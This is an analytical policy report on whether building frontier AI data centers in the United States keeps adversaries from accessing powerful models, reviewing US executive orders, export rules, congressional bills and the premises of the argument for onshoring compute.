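# Building Frontier AI Clusters in the United States as a National-Security Measure

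## What the claim is, and the terms needed to judge it

Since January 2025, the US government has treated building large AI computing clusters on American soil as a matter of national security. President Joe Biden gave one reason in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, which he signed on January 14, 2025. He wrote that building AI in the United States "will help prevent adversaries from gaining access to ..." in ways that harm the country's military and security. In US policy, "adversaries" means mainly China, but also Russia, Iran and North Korea.

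Biden also claimed in the same passage that building at home lets the government go on using AI for national-security missions and keeps the country from depending on foreign infrastructure to develop and run powerful AI. The three claims can be true or false independently. A country could have every cluster it needs at home and still have its best models stolen. It could also rent all its computing from a close ally and have none stolen, while depending on that ally completely. The rest of this report tests the claim about adversaries, called the access claim from here on, and discusses missions and dependence only where they bear on it.

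The access claim is modest as worded, because "help prevent" could mean contributing only a little to prevention. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, has the same hedge but a clearer scope. It covers domestic data centers for both training and operating powerful models, whereas "building AI" in the order could mean only making them.

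President Donald Trump revoked the order in July 2025. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also in the Federal Register, ties AI data centers to national security but does not repeat the access claim. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, raised the same concern in August 2026. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of AI models, sabotage and covert surveillance among the risks of putting such facilities abroad.

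### What a cluster is and what it holds

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). An AI cluster is a large number of these chips networked to work as one machine, in one or more data centers. The chips sit in fridge-sized racks and need the surrounding cooling equipment, transformers and generators to keep running.

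Frontier AI means models that match or surpass the best in existence when they are developed. Executive Order 14141 similarly defines a "frontier AI data center" as one that can produce, within a reasonable time, a model that approximately matches or beats the state of the art in performance or in the compute used to develop it. The definition sets no number of chips, so the threshold rises quickly as the state of the art advances. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026.

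The Brookings researchers name four valuable things inside such a building: chips, model weights, training data and proprietary software. An adversary would gain something different from each.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it outputs for a given input. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Because weights are data, a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may not notice.

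Stealing chips means physically removing them, and it gives a thief computing capacity but no particular model. Some chips are easier to steal than others. Brookings notes that a standalone Nvidia H100 or H200 is portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, is much harder to steal. Stolen training data and software would help a rival build its own model, if it had the chips and the engineers.

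Someone with an account can also use a model by sending it requests and reading the answers, without having its weights or handling any chips. The phrase "gaining access to, and using" is broad enough to cover this customer as well as a thief.

### Training and inference

Training produces a model's weights. Software processes a vast amount of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights until the model predicts that data well. Inference means using the finished weights to answer requests.

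In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Nikita Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations and a single chatbot reply around 10^14, so one training run takes as much arithmetic as about a trillion replies. AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release as on the final training run, and some of that research is itself inference.

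Training can be done almost anywhere with enough power, because no customer is waiting for the result. It takes weeks or months and produces a file of weights that can be sent over a cable. Users notice delay when they ask a question, so companies benefit from running inference near them, which also lowers network costs. Training also doesn't have to happen at a single site. The largest American power plant has a capacity of around 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky writes that a frontier run could need 10 by the end of the decade. Companies could then train one model across several data centers joined by fiber-optic cable. Many places are still unsuitable, because a site needs a very large, steady supply of electricity, cooling, skilled labor and, outside the United States, often a license to import the chips.

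This is a problem for the access claim, because keeping all training in the United States would not keep all weights there. Training is easier to keep in the country than answering requests, since customers have no reason to care where training happens. But a company that wants to use a data center in Abu Dhabi to answer requests has to put a copy of the weights there, and a thief who takes that copy has the same model as one who broke into the training site.

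Data centers don't divide neatly into training and inference sites. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), OpenAI reported running early training and inference workloads at the same new site in Abilene, Texas.

### Megawatts, chips and households

Companies usually state a cluster's size in electrical power, using megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions). For example, the eight buildings at the Abilene site are to hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each and need 1.2 gigawatts in all, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Abilene is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project of OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

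Eight times 50,000 is 400,000 chips. Dividing 1.2 gigawatts by that number gives 3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the cooling, networking and lighting. An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to *Energy use in homes*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which works out at a constant draw of 1.2 kilowatts. So each chip needs as much power as two and a half homes, and the finished site, running flat out, as much as a million. Scaled to round numbers:

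| Power of the whole site | Blackwell-type chips | Average US households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | about 330 | about 830 |
| 100 megawatts | about 33,000 | about 83,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | about 330,000 | about 830,000 |

Other figures are similar. OpenAI expected to run over 2 million chips on over 5 gigawatts, or roughly 400,000 per gigawatt. In *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, the International Energy Agency says a 100-megawatt AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. It puts a conventional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts, so Abilene has the power capacity of at least 48 of them.

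Some sources count the power of the whole facility and others only "IT power", the share that reaches the computing hardware, so figures for different sites may not be directly comparable. Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch's ranking for November 2026, lists Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.15 gigawatts for the whole site. The largest cluster on the list, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Epoch expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

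### Location, ownership, operation and use

People often speak of an "American" cluster as though the word had one meaning. It can refer to where the cluster stands, who owns it, who operates it or who may use it. Epoch AI lists owners and users separately, and at many of the largest sites they differ:

| Cluster | Location | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta |
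| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner | New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 |
| Sines Data Campus | Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | G42 | OpenAI |

Even the word "owner" can be ambiguous, because different companies may own different parts of a cluster. In Abilene, a company called Crusoe put up the buildings and Oracle owns the hardware inside them. Biden's order allowed for such arrangements in its plan for leasing federal land, which did not require a facility's owner to operate it.

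Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in the United Arab Emirates, is the clearest case of a split between a cluster's location, owner, operator and users. Its first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. According to the partners' joint announcement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on mohamedbinzayed.ae, the website of the country's president, the Emirati firm G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it using Nvidia chips. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that it had worked out the agreement in close coordination with the US government, and that the site could serve people within 2,000 miles. So the site and its owner are Emirati, the operators and the chip designer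 are American, and the users could be almost anyone in the region whom OpenAI accepts as a customer.

Lake Mariner is nearly the reverse case, because the chips are in New York State and G42 is among the users. Such a customer can use the chips without entering the country. This is called remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company.

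Location, ownership, operation and use each give power to a different party. Location determines which country's courts and air defenses cover the building. The Brookings researchers point out that a host government, even a close ally, may have legal authority to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. The owner can choose its tenants. The operator's staff hold the passwords and door keys, and the user decides which model's weights go onto the machines. An attacker who steals an administrator's password over the internet has attacked the operator, and could do so whether the cluster is in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

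Export controls, another tool for keeping powerful AI from adversaries, are US rules that require a license to send listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. The trade-law summary *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a rule that took effect in November 2023 requires a license for controlled chips anywhere in the world if the company receiving them has its headquarters in certain countries, including China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese firm's data center in Malaysia but may not cover an American firm's data center there. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which ended its presumption that it would refuse licenses to sell China the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The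 bureau now decides case by case, provided that the sale meets the security requirements it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). China can thus obtain some capable chips with American permission, regardless of where American companies build their own clusters.

The access claim is about location, so a fair test would compare a data center in Texas with one abroad that has the same chips, owner, operator, security and customers. Real cases rarely allow this comparison, because moving across a border tends to change several of these at once. This makes it easy to credit American soil with protection that comes from an American operator's guards and software. Biden's order has a separate term for that kind of protection, "lab-security measures", meaning steps against threats to a data center and against unauthorized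 access to what it holds. The definition does not depend on which country the data center is in.

The test also requires a cluster that would otherwise have been built abroad. Building such a cluster in the United States is onshoring. A new site in Ohio that replaces nothing overseas adds to American compute, but it doesn't reduce the model weights or chips located abroad.

### The kinds of evidence

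Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they differ in strength. Legal texts show what the government has asked of companies that build clusters, but not what effect the requirements had. The order gives only the conclusion of its argument, so the premises need to be laid out one by one. Security studies use expert judgment and past attacks to estimate what it takes to steal model weights from a well-guarded site. Counts of existing clusters and economic models of future ones help show how much construction federal policy can influence. Case reports describe attacks on data centers, but the attacks are few and mostly recent. Records of how adversaries have obtained powerful AI are the most direct test, but they cover only the cases that someone noticed and made public.

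## What federal orders and rules have required since 2024

Executive orders and national security memoranda are instructions from the president to federal agencies. A president usually can't use them to dictate how a private company runs a data center on its own land. A president who wants something from an AI company has to attach conditions to something the company needs from the government, such as land, a loan or a contract. Export rules, however, bind companies directly, because Congress has given the Commerce Department the power to license what companies send abroad.

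These texts record intentions and obligations, but not results. A lease can set a target date for a data center that is never built, and a company can meet every security standard in its lease and still have its model weights stolen. Two of the most demanding texts from this period also lasted only a few months.

### National Security Memorandum 25

The Biden administration issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, less than three months before Executive Order 14141. In it, Biden wrote that the United States had to keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building its most advanced AI computing infrastructure to maintain its lead in AI. He told the office of the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits and better incentives for that infrastructure, including the power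 plants, transmission lines and fiber links around it. The Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated their own computing facilities.

In a separate part of the memorandum, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI advances, and that such competitors had used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and hacking to collect American science in the past. All four methods can also be used against a cluster in the United States. He also mentioned foreign rules that make companies transfer technology or keep data inside a country's borders, which affect only companies that do business there. Avoiding those rules is one reason to build at home, although Biden did not present it as one.

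This part imposed new duties on agencies but not on AI companies. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreign purchases of American companies, had to consider whether a deal would expose proprietary information about training or using powerful AI. The AI Safety Institute, an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to test AI companies' frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but only if the companies volunteered.

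Lael Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, gave an economic reason for building at home. She said that some American technologies and supply chains had moved offshore because the government failed to support them, and that staying ahead in frontier AI would require large data centers in the United States. Her concern was that the AI industry would leave too, which is a separate problem from theft. A policy that addresses one may not address the other.

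### Executive Order 14141: leases with security terms

Executive Order 14141 turned these aims into a program for leasing federal land. The order required the secretaries of defense and energy each to find, "if possible", at least three suitable sites on land their departments managed. Companies would compete to lease the sites and build frontier AI data centers there on a tight schedule.

| Date | Step |
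|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites |
| March 31, 2025 | The departments invite proposals, with 30 days to reply |
| June 30, 2025 | The departments announce any winners and the framework for leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies finish issuing construction permits |
| January 1, 2026 | Construction begins |
| December 31, 2027 | The sites run at full capacity |

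The last two dates were targets for the leases to include, and the order set no penalty for missing them.

The government offered land and quick permits but no money. Leaseholders had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and decommissioning. They also had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.

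Biden's order required companies leasing the land to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These had to cover everything on the site, and the order specifically named model weights. NIST and the AI Safety Institute were to choose from existing standards, and the institute was also to write new guidelines for frontier AI. In January 2025, companies therefore knew they would have to protect their weights, but not how well. Applicants also had to submit their own security plans, including rules on which people and materials could enter the site.

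A related provision gave the Defense Department one year to issue regulations requiring stronger protection for computing equipment on its sites and setting penalties for violations. The Energy Department was to impose much the same requirements on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

To lease the land, a company that would own or operate a frontier data center had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations to assess the national-security risks of models made, run or stored there. Such testing had been voluntary under NSM-25.

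Another term required companies to report investments from anyone involved in building, owning or running the site, or in developing or using the models on it. The secretary of defense or energy could then make the company limit the role of any person or source of money on national-security grounds. This term addressed a risk that fences and firewalls don't, since an adversary who invests may be able to request information that would otherwise have to be stolen.

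The remaining two security terms mainly served the order's other two reasons for building at home, which were to support national-security missions and to reduce dependence on foreign factories. Companies had to take part in regular assessments of their models' national-security implications and, where appropriate, commit to giving the government access to those models at market rates or better. They also had to buy an "appropriate" share of their most advanced chips from factories in the United States, as far as practicable, or else draw up a plan to qualify such chips for their data centers. The government would have decided what share was appropriate.

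These terms applied only to federal sites. A company that built on private land could avoid them, along with the clean-power requirement, and would lose only the federal land and the help with permits. Even on federal sites, the secretaries had some freedom to leave terms out, because the order required the terms only as far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed. Biden's order also included the standard provision that outside parties could not sue to enforce it.

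Biden's order also supported building AI infrastructure abroad. Section 10 gave the State Department 90 days to draw up a plan with allies and partners for speeding up "trusted AI infrastructure around the world". The plan was to cover permits, power, investment, and stronger cyber, physical and supply-chain security at the sites. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the access claim. If security measures can make a cluster in an allied country trustworthy, then they provide much of the protection, and a cluster in Texas without them might be less safe than the one abroad.

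### The AI Diffusion Rule

The day before Biden signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt with weights and location much more directly. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries, including the UAE and Portugal, fell into a middle group that faced limits.

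For the first time, the bureau also required an export license for model weights. The requirement covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations, roughly Ostrovsky's estimate for a recent frontier training run. Open-weight models were exempt because a license would not limit access to weights that anyone can already download.

A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies could still store controlled weights in a middle-group country if it met the rule's security conditions there. An American company could, for example, run its model on servers in Abu Dhabi if it protected the weights stored there to a federal standard. The bureau meant to refuse most other applications.

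The rule's limits on location worked through a special status for large, trusted operators, called Universal Validated End User. A company with this status could ship chips to its data centers in the middle group without a separate license each time. It was worth having, because the rule otherwise capped most chip sales to each of those countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. In exchange, the company accepted limits on where it put its AI computing power:

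- at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 allies;
- no more than 7 percent in any single middle-group country;
- for companies with American headquarters, at least 50 percent in the United States itself.

An American cloud company with a million identical chips would thus have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States and another 250,000 there or in allied countries. It could have put at most 70,000 in the UAE.

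This was the closest the federal government came to requiring onshoring. But the 50 percent floor would have changed plans only for companies that intended to put more than half of their computing power abroad, and a company could avoid the floor by doing without the special status. The security conditions on weights had a wider reach, since they mattered even to a company that kept 90 percent of its chips at home and ran one small data center overseas.

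No part of the rule took full effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Older license requirements for chips stayed in place, but the department abandoned the control on weights and its security conditions along with the rest of the rule. That same week, Trump toured the Gulf to announce large AI projects there.

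### Executive Order 14318 and the end of the lease program

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14141 in one sentence of Executive Order 14318. Biden's order had lasted 190 days. Its deadlines for finding sites, inviting proposals and choosing winners had passed, but the Defense Department's regulations on protecting hardware were not due for another six months.

Trump's order, also published in the Federal Register, keeps the idea of building on federal land but drops most of the conditions.

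| | Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Frontier AI data centers on leased federal land, and their power supply | AI data centers needing over 100 megawatts, and projects that supply their parts, on any land |
| Federal land | Defense and Energy sites, with Interior land for clean power | Interior, Energy and military land |
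| Target for full operation | End of 2027 | None |
| Power | New clean power matching use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment can all qualify for help |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Security of weights | Compulsory federal standards | No term |
| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No term |
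| Investors | Reporting, and limits on security grounds | No term |
| Government access to models | Commitment to provide access at market rates or better | No term |
| American chips | A share of purchases, or a plan to qualify them | No purchase duty; chip factories can qualify for help |
| Building abroad | Plan with allies | No term |

A project qualifies for help under Trump's order if it involves at least $500 million in committed spending, adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, protects national security, or has a cabinet secretary's designation. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, so every such project meets the electrical load test. A site with more than about 33,000 Blackwell chips would qualify this way. The other three tests matter only for suppliers, such as a transformer factory or a gas pipeline. A large data center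 can therefore get faster permits without anyone asking whether it protects national security or whom it protects against.

Most of the order is meant to speed up permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act makes agencies study the environmental effects of major federal actions, and Trump told them to find or create exemptions for qualifying projects. He also told them to presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control to trigger such a study. The Environmental Protection Agency was to speed up permits on federal and private land, and to identify polluted former industrial sites for reuse. Biden had also wanted faster permits, but mainly for the sites he was leasing out, whereas Trump's order helps a much larger group of builders and attaches far fewer conditions.

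The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet for the order, gives economic prosperity, national security and scientific leadership as reasons for a rapid buildout. The order's references to security are just as general. Financial support must be "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of troops and bases. The secretary of defense could use that wording to demand strong protection for model weights in a lease, and nothing in the order prevents the energy secretary from doing the same, but neither is required to any longer.

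Trump signed another order the same day to promote exports of American AI. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) describes a program to assess "full-stack" packages of AI technology for priority treatment. Like Biden, Trump encouraged clusters at home while helping American companies supply AI abroad.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan earlier that day. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a trade press article, describes Executive Order 14318 as carrying out the plan's second part, on infrastructure. The order and the plan match closely on permits and land, but the plan also contains security recommendations that the order left out.

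The plan's most specific recommendation concerns data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. According to the plan, the government will probably use AI on some of its most sensitive data, so the data centers running those models must be able to resist the most capable foreign states. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST work with industry on new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's role includes work by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

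For the rest of the industry, the plan recommends building the domestic AI computing stack on American products and keeping adversaries' equipment out of the power and telecommunications networks that support it. It also recommends that agencies work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders.

These recommendations show that the Trump administration still wanted to prevent theft. But the plan binds nobody until an agency acts on it, and the strictest standard it proposes is for data centers that handle government secrets. The models an adversary might most want to copy run much of the time in commercial data centers, serving ordinary customers, and the plan relies on cooperation to protect them there.

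### The orders and memoranda of 2026

Trump returned to the subject in June 2026, issuing two documents in four days. The first was Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). One of its stated aims is to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but most of its instructions are about defending computer systems against hackers who use AI. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their own defenses and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

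The part on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added that nothing in this part authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. The order thus revives the cooperation on testing that Biden had made a lease condition, but makes it voluntary, opens it to all developers regardless of where their clusters are, and focuses it on hacking.

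Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, called the order a solid step in Stars and Stripes in June 2026, but objected that it left out infrastructure. He wanted the Pentagon to treat data centers, chip factories and power grids as it treats airfields and fuel depots, and to plan with utilities and governors for sabotage and grid failures. He is right that the order does not address where clusters are located or how they get their power. But his argument is mainly about disruption, and an enemy that cuts the power to a data center gains no access to the models inside. Concentrating military computing in a few large American sites could also make such attacks more tempting.

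Trump filled part of this gap on June 5 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, the last major Biden document on AI and national security covered here. The White House's reasons had little to do with clusters. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says Biden's memorandum burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

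Two passages of NSPM-11 concern data centers. In one, Trump gave officials 90 days, or until early September, to produce a roadmap for giving the security agencies enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money. This takes up the Action Plan's idea of specially protected data centers for government work.

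Under the other passage, the secretaries of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" private companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The government may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet employees, support security research and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. The memorandum also names distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. An adversary can do that through a customer account, without going near the cluster.

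GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. The memorandum requires the agencies to offer help, but an AI company that sells nothing to the security agencies could decline it without breaking any of the memorandum's rules.

Companies that do sell to the agencies face firmer terms. Trump told the agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These duties come from the contract, so they apply wherever a system's servers are. They do more to protect the government's use of AI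 than to prevent theft of the weights.

The 2026 documents reach more companies than Biden's lease terms but require less of each. Biden's standards for model weights would have covered a handful of federal sites, and he revealed little about how strict they would be. Trump's partnerships could cover every frontier cluster in the country. The protection they add depends on which companies join and what they agree to do, and the memorandum sets no minimum for either.

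In September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Readers looking for later federal policy on AI clusters may need to search for "SI" instead of "AI".

### Bills in Congress

A law is harder to undo than an executive order, which a president can revoke, as happened with Biden's. Congress has tried to set rules on AI chips and data centers through its annual defense bills.

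The GAIN AI Act of 2025 tied exports to domestic supply more directly than any other proposal. It would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Its supporters argued that when chips are scarce, each one sold to a rival leaves one fewer for American clusters. The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

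Unlike the access claim, this approach treats the supply of chips as a contest. Under the GAIN AI Act, a Chinese company might have received fewer chips because Americans bought them first. The act would not have protected the model weights on chips that stayed in the United States. It also would have had little effect in a year when American data centers lacked electricity rather than chips, because buyers who couldn't power more chips would have had no reason to use a right of first refusal.

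In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee voted down amendments on data centers to the 2027 defense authorization bill while approving provisions on minerals and nuclear energy (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). Later that month, House members working on a separate 2027 bill to fund the Pentagon added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military installations (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Trump had opened military land to data centers a year earlier, so some lawmakers evidently wanted a closer look at what companies would build there.

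The House passed its defense policy bill on July 22, 2026. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed on. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a study of the Defense Department's semiconductor requirements and a pilot program on automated data-security tools for AI systems, but neither regulates where companies build clusters.

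The bill's export provisions could matter more. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that three measures limiting exports of chips and chipmaking machines are now part of it:

- The AI Overwatch Act, as its sponsors introduced it, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.
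- The Chip Security Act, in its original form, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, so that smuggled ones are easier to find.
- The Match Act deals with the machines that make chips.

The first of these would give Congress a check on exports such as Nvidia H200 sales to China, which the Commerce Department has considered case by case since January 2026. All three would apply to chips and machines sent abroad, regardless of how many clusters American companies build at home. Bloomberg reported on December 8 that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days with bipartisan support, but they were not yet law.

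## The argument for building at home, premise by premise

Biden stated the access claim in one sentence of Executive Order 14141 and gave no argument for it, but people close to the order did. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, gave one in a briefing to reporters. Ben Della Rocca, who led the drafting at the National Security Council, explained his reasoning in the ChinaTalk interview *Energy*. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta made the most detailed case in *Compute in America* (2024), a series on AI data centers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

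None of them set the argument out in steps. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI systems will matter militarily.
2. Building them will take very large clusters.
3. Those clusters will go abroad if power is slow to arrive at home.
4. Clusters abroad are easier to steal from, coerce or divert.
5. US agencies can protect and oversee what stands on American soil.
6. Therefore, building at home reduces adversaries' access to powerful AI.

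The first five statements are empirical, although the fifth also depends on what the law lets agencies do. The sixth is an inference, and it could be false even if the first five are true, because an adversary may have ways of getting powerful AI that don't involve the cluster.

Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that leadership in AI would depend more and more on where companies could build fastest. That is a reason to speed up construction even if nobody ever steals a model, so his argument does not need every premise. Chhabra stated the full conclusion. "It will also prevent our adversaries from accessing these powerful systems," he said of domestic data centers, according to Nagle (2025), in *Biden to issue executive order to bolster AI infrastructure in the US*. That is a stronger claim than Biden's "help prevent". Chhabra also said, according to Insurance Journal, that the most powerful models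 should be "trained and stored securely" in the United States, but he left open whether keeping them in the country would itself make them secure or whether they would need further protection.

### Military value and cluster size

Chhabra told reporters that existing systems had remarkable potential for military use. He also saw serious risks in cyberattacks and the engineering of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fist was thinking of systems a few years away that could carry out massive cyberattacks on their own or automate scientific research.

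Few people doubt that AI is useful to armed forces, so the weakest part of the premise is probably the claim that they need frontier models. Fist and Datta themselves cite a logistics planning tool from 1991, which within four years had saved enough money to cover 30 years of AI research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That tool did not need a giant cluster. If an adversary can do most of what it wants with last year's model, keeping this year's model from it achieves less than the argument assumes. The Institute for Progress (2025) narrowed the premise in a submission to the Trump administration. It wanted to keep adversaries from getting models with capabilities that strongly favor attackers, in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and to support open release of the rest.

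The second premise is about size. According to *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Parvini, 2025), Chhabra expected leading developers to want training data centers of up to 5 gigawatts by around 2028. Five gigawatts is about four times the power of the largest cluster in Epoch AI's ranking for November 2026.

Fist and Datta worked out a similar figure for 2030 in the second part of their series for the Institute for Progress, published in October 2024. The compute used to train the most demanding models had been growing about fivefold a year. Companies can achieve some of that growth without bigger clusters, by training for longer or using more of each chip's capacity. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but its cluster was about six times as powerful. Training lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the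 chips ran at 33 percent of their theoretical peak instead of 20 percent.

Such savings are limited. Fist and Datta calculated that perfect use of the chips would save at most another factor of 2.5. Longer training would save at most a factor of 4.4, because a company that needs more than about 14 months would do better to wait for improved chips and software. Together, the two would save a factor of 11. With compute growing fivefold a year, companies would use that up in about 18 months and would then need larger clusters.

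This calculation assumes that the growth continues, and more efficient algorithms could slow it. Fist and Datta estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, but they argued that companies spend the savings on more capable models rather than smaller clusters.

That answer works for companies at the frontier, but it weakens the argument for building at home. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that takes a 5-gigawatt cluster today would take about 190 megawatts in three years, even without better chips. The need for huge clusters therefore holds back a rival that wants to match the frontier now much more than one willing to follow a few years behind.

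### Whether the clusters would leave

AI companies care much more about getting power quickly than about getting it cheaply. The third part of the series, a policy playbook that the Institute for Progress published in early 2025, puts the cost of building a data center at about $11,250 a year for each Nvidia H100 chip, spread over four years, and the cost of electricity for that chip at about $550 a year. So every month that chips wait for a grid connection is expensive. In an economic model for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips Robins et al. estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. They conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to start a year sooner.

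A company that could get power much earlier in the Gulf would thus have a strong reason to build there. In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), Buchanan and Collins, two former Biden White House officials, expected American companies to feel this pressure if the United States didn't add enough generating capacity. Fist and Datta had already seen signs of it in 2024. Scala, an American-owned company, had pitched a campus of nearly 5 gigawatts in Brazil, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati firm G42.

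By their main estimate, AI data centers worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 gigawatts. They concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built outside the United States.

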